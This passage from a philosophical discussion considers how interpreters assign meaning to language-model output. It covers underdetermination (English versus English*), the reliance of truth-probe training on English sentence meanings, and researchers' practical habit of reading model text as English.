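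An interpreter has much less evidence about a system that produces only text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English\* speakers write texts with the same patterns as ours but different meanings, so reading the output as English\* would fit it just as well as reading it as English. An interpreter who chooses English has to rely on something besides the output, such as the text the model was trained on. The interpreter can use this fact about the model's history without supposing that the model intends to speak English.

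Tests with probes also rely on ordinary meanings, but those of the sentences researchers give to the model. To train a probe for truth, researchers need sentences already sorted into true and false, and they sort them by what the sentences mean in English. The people who write or select these sentences mean them as English, so even someone who thinks a chatbot's replies are meaningless can accept the procedure.

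In practice, researchers read a model's output as English because doing so is quick and the resulting predictions are usually right. If an agent wrote "The meeting is in Madrid" and then booked a train to Barcelona, researchers would have to reconsider either what it believed or what it meant by "Madrid", and they couldn't tell which from that booking alone.
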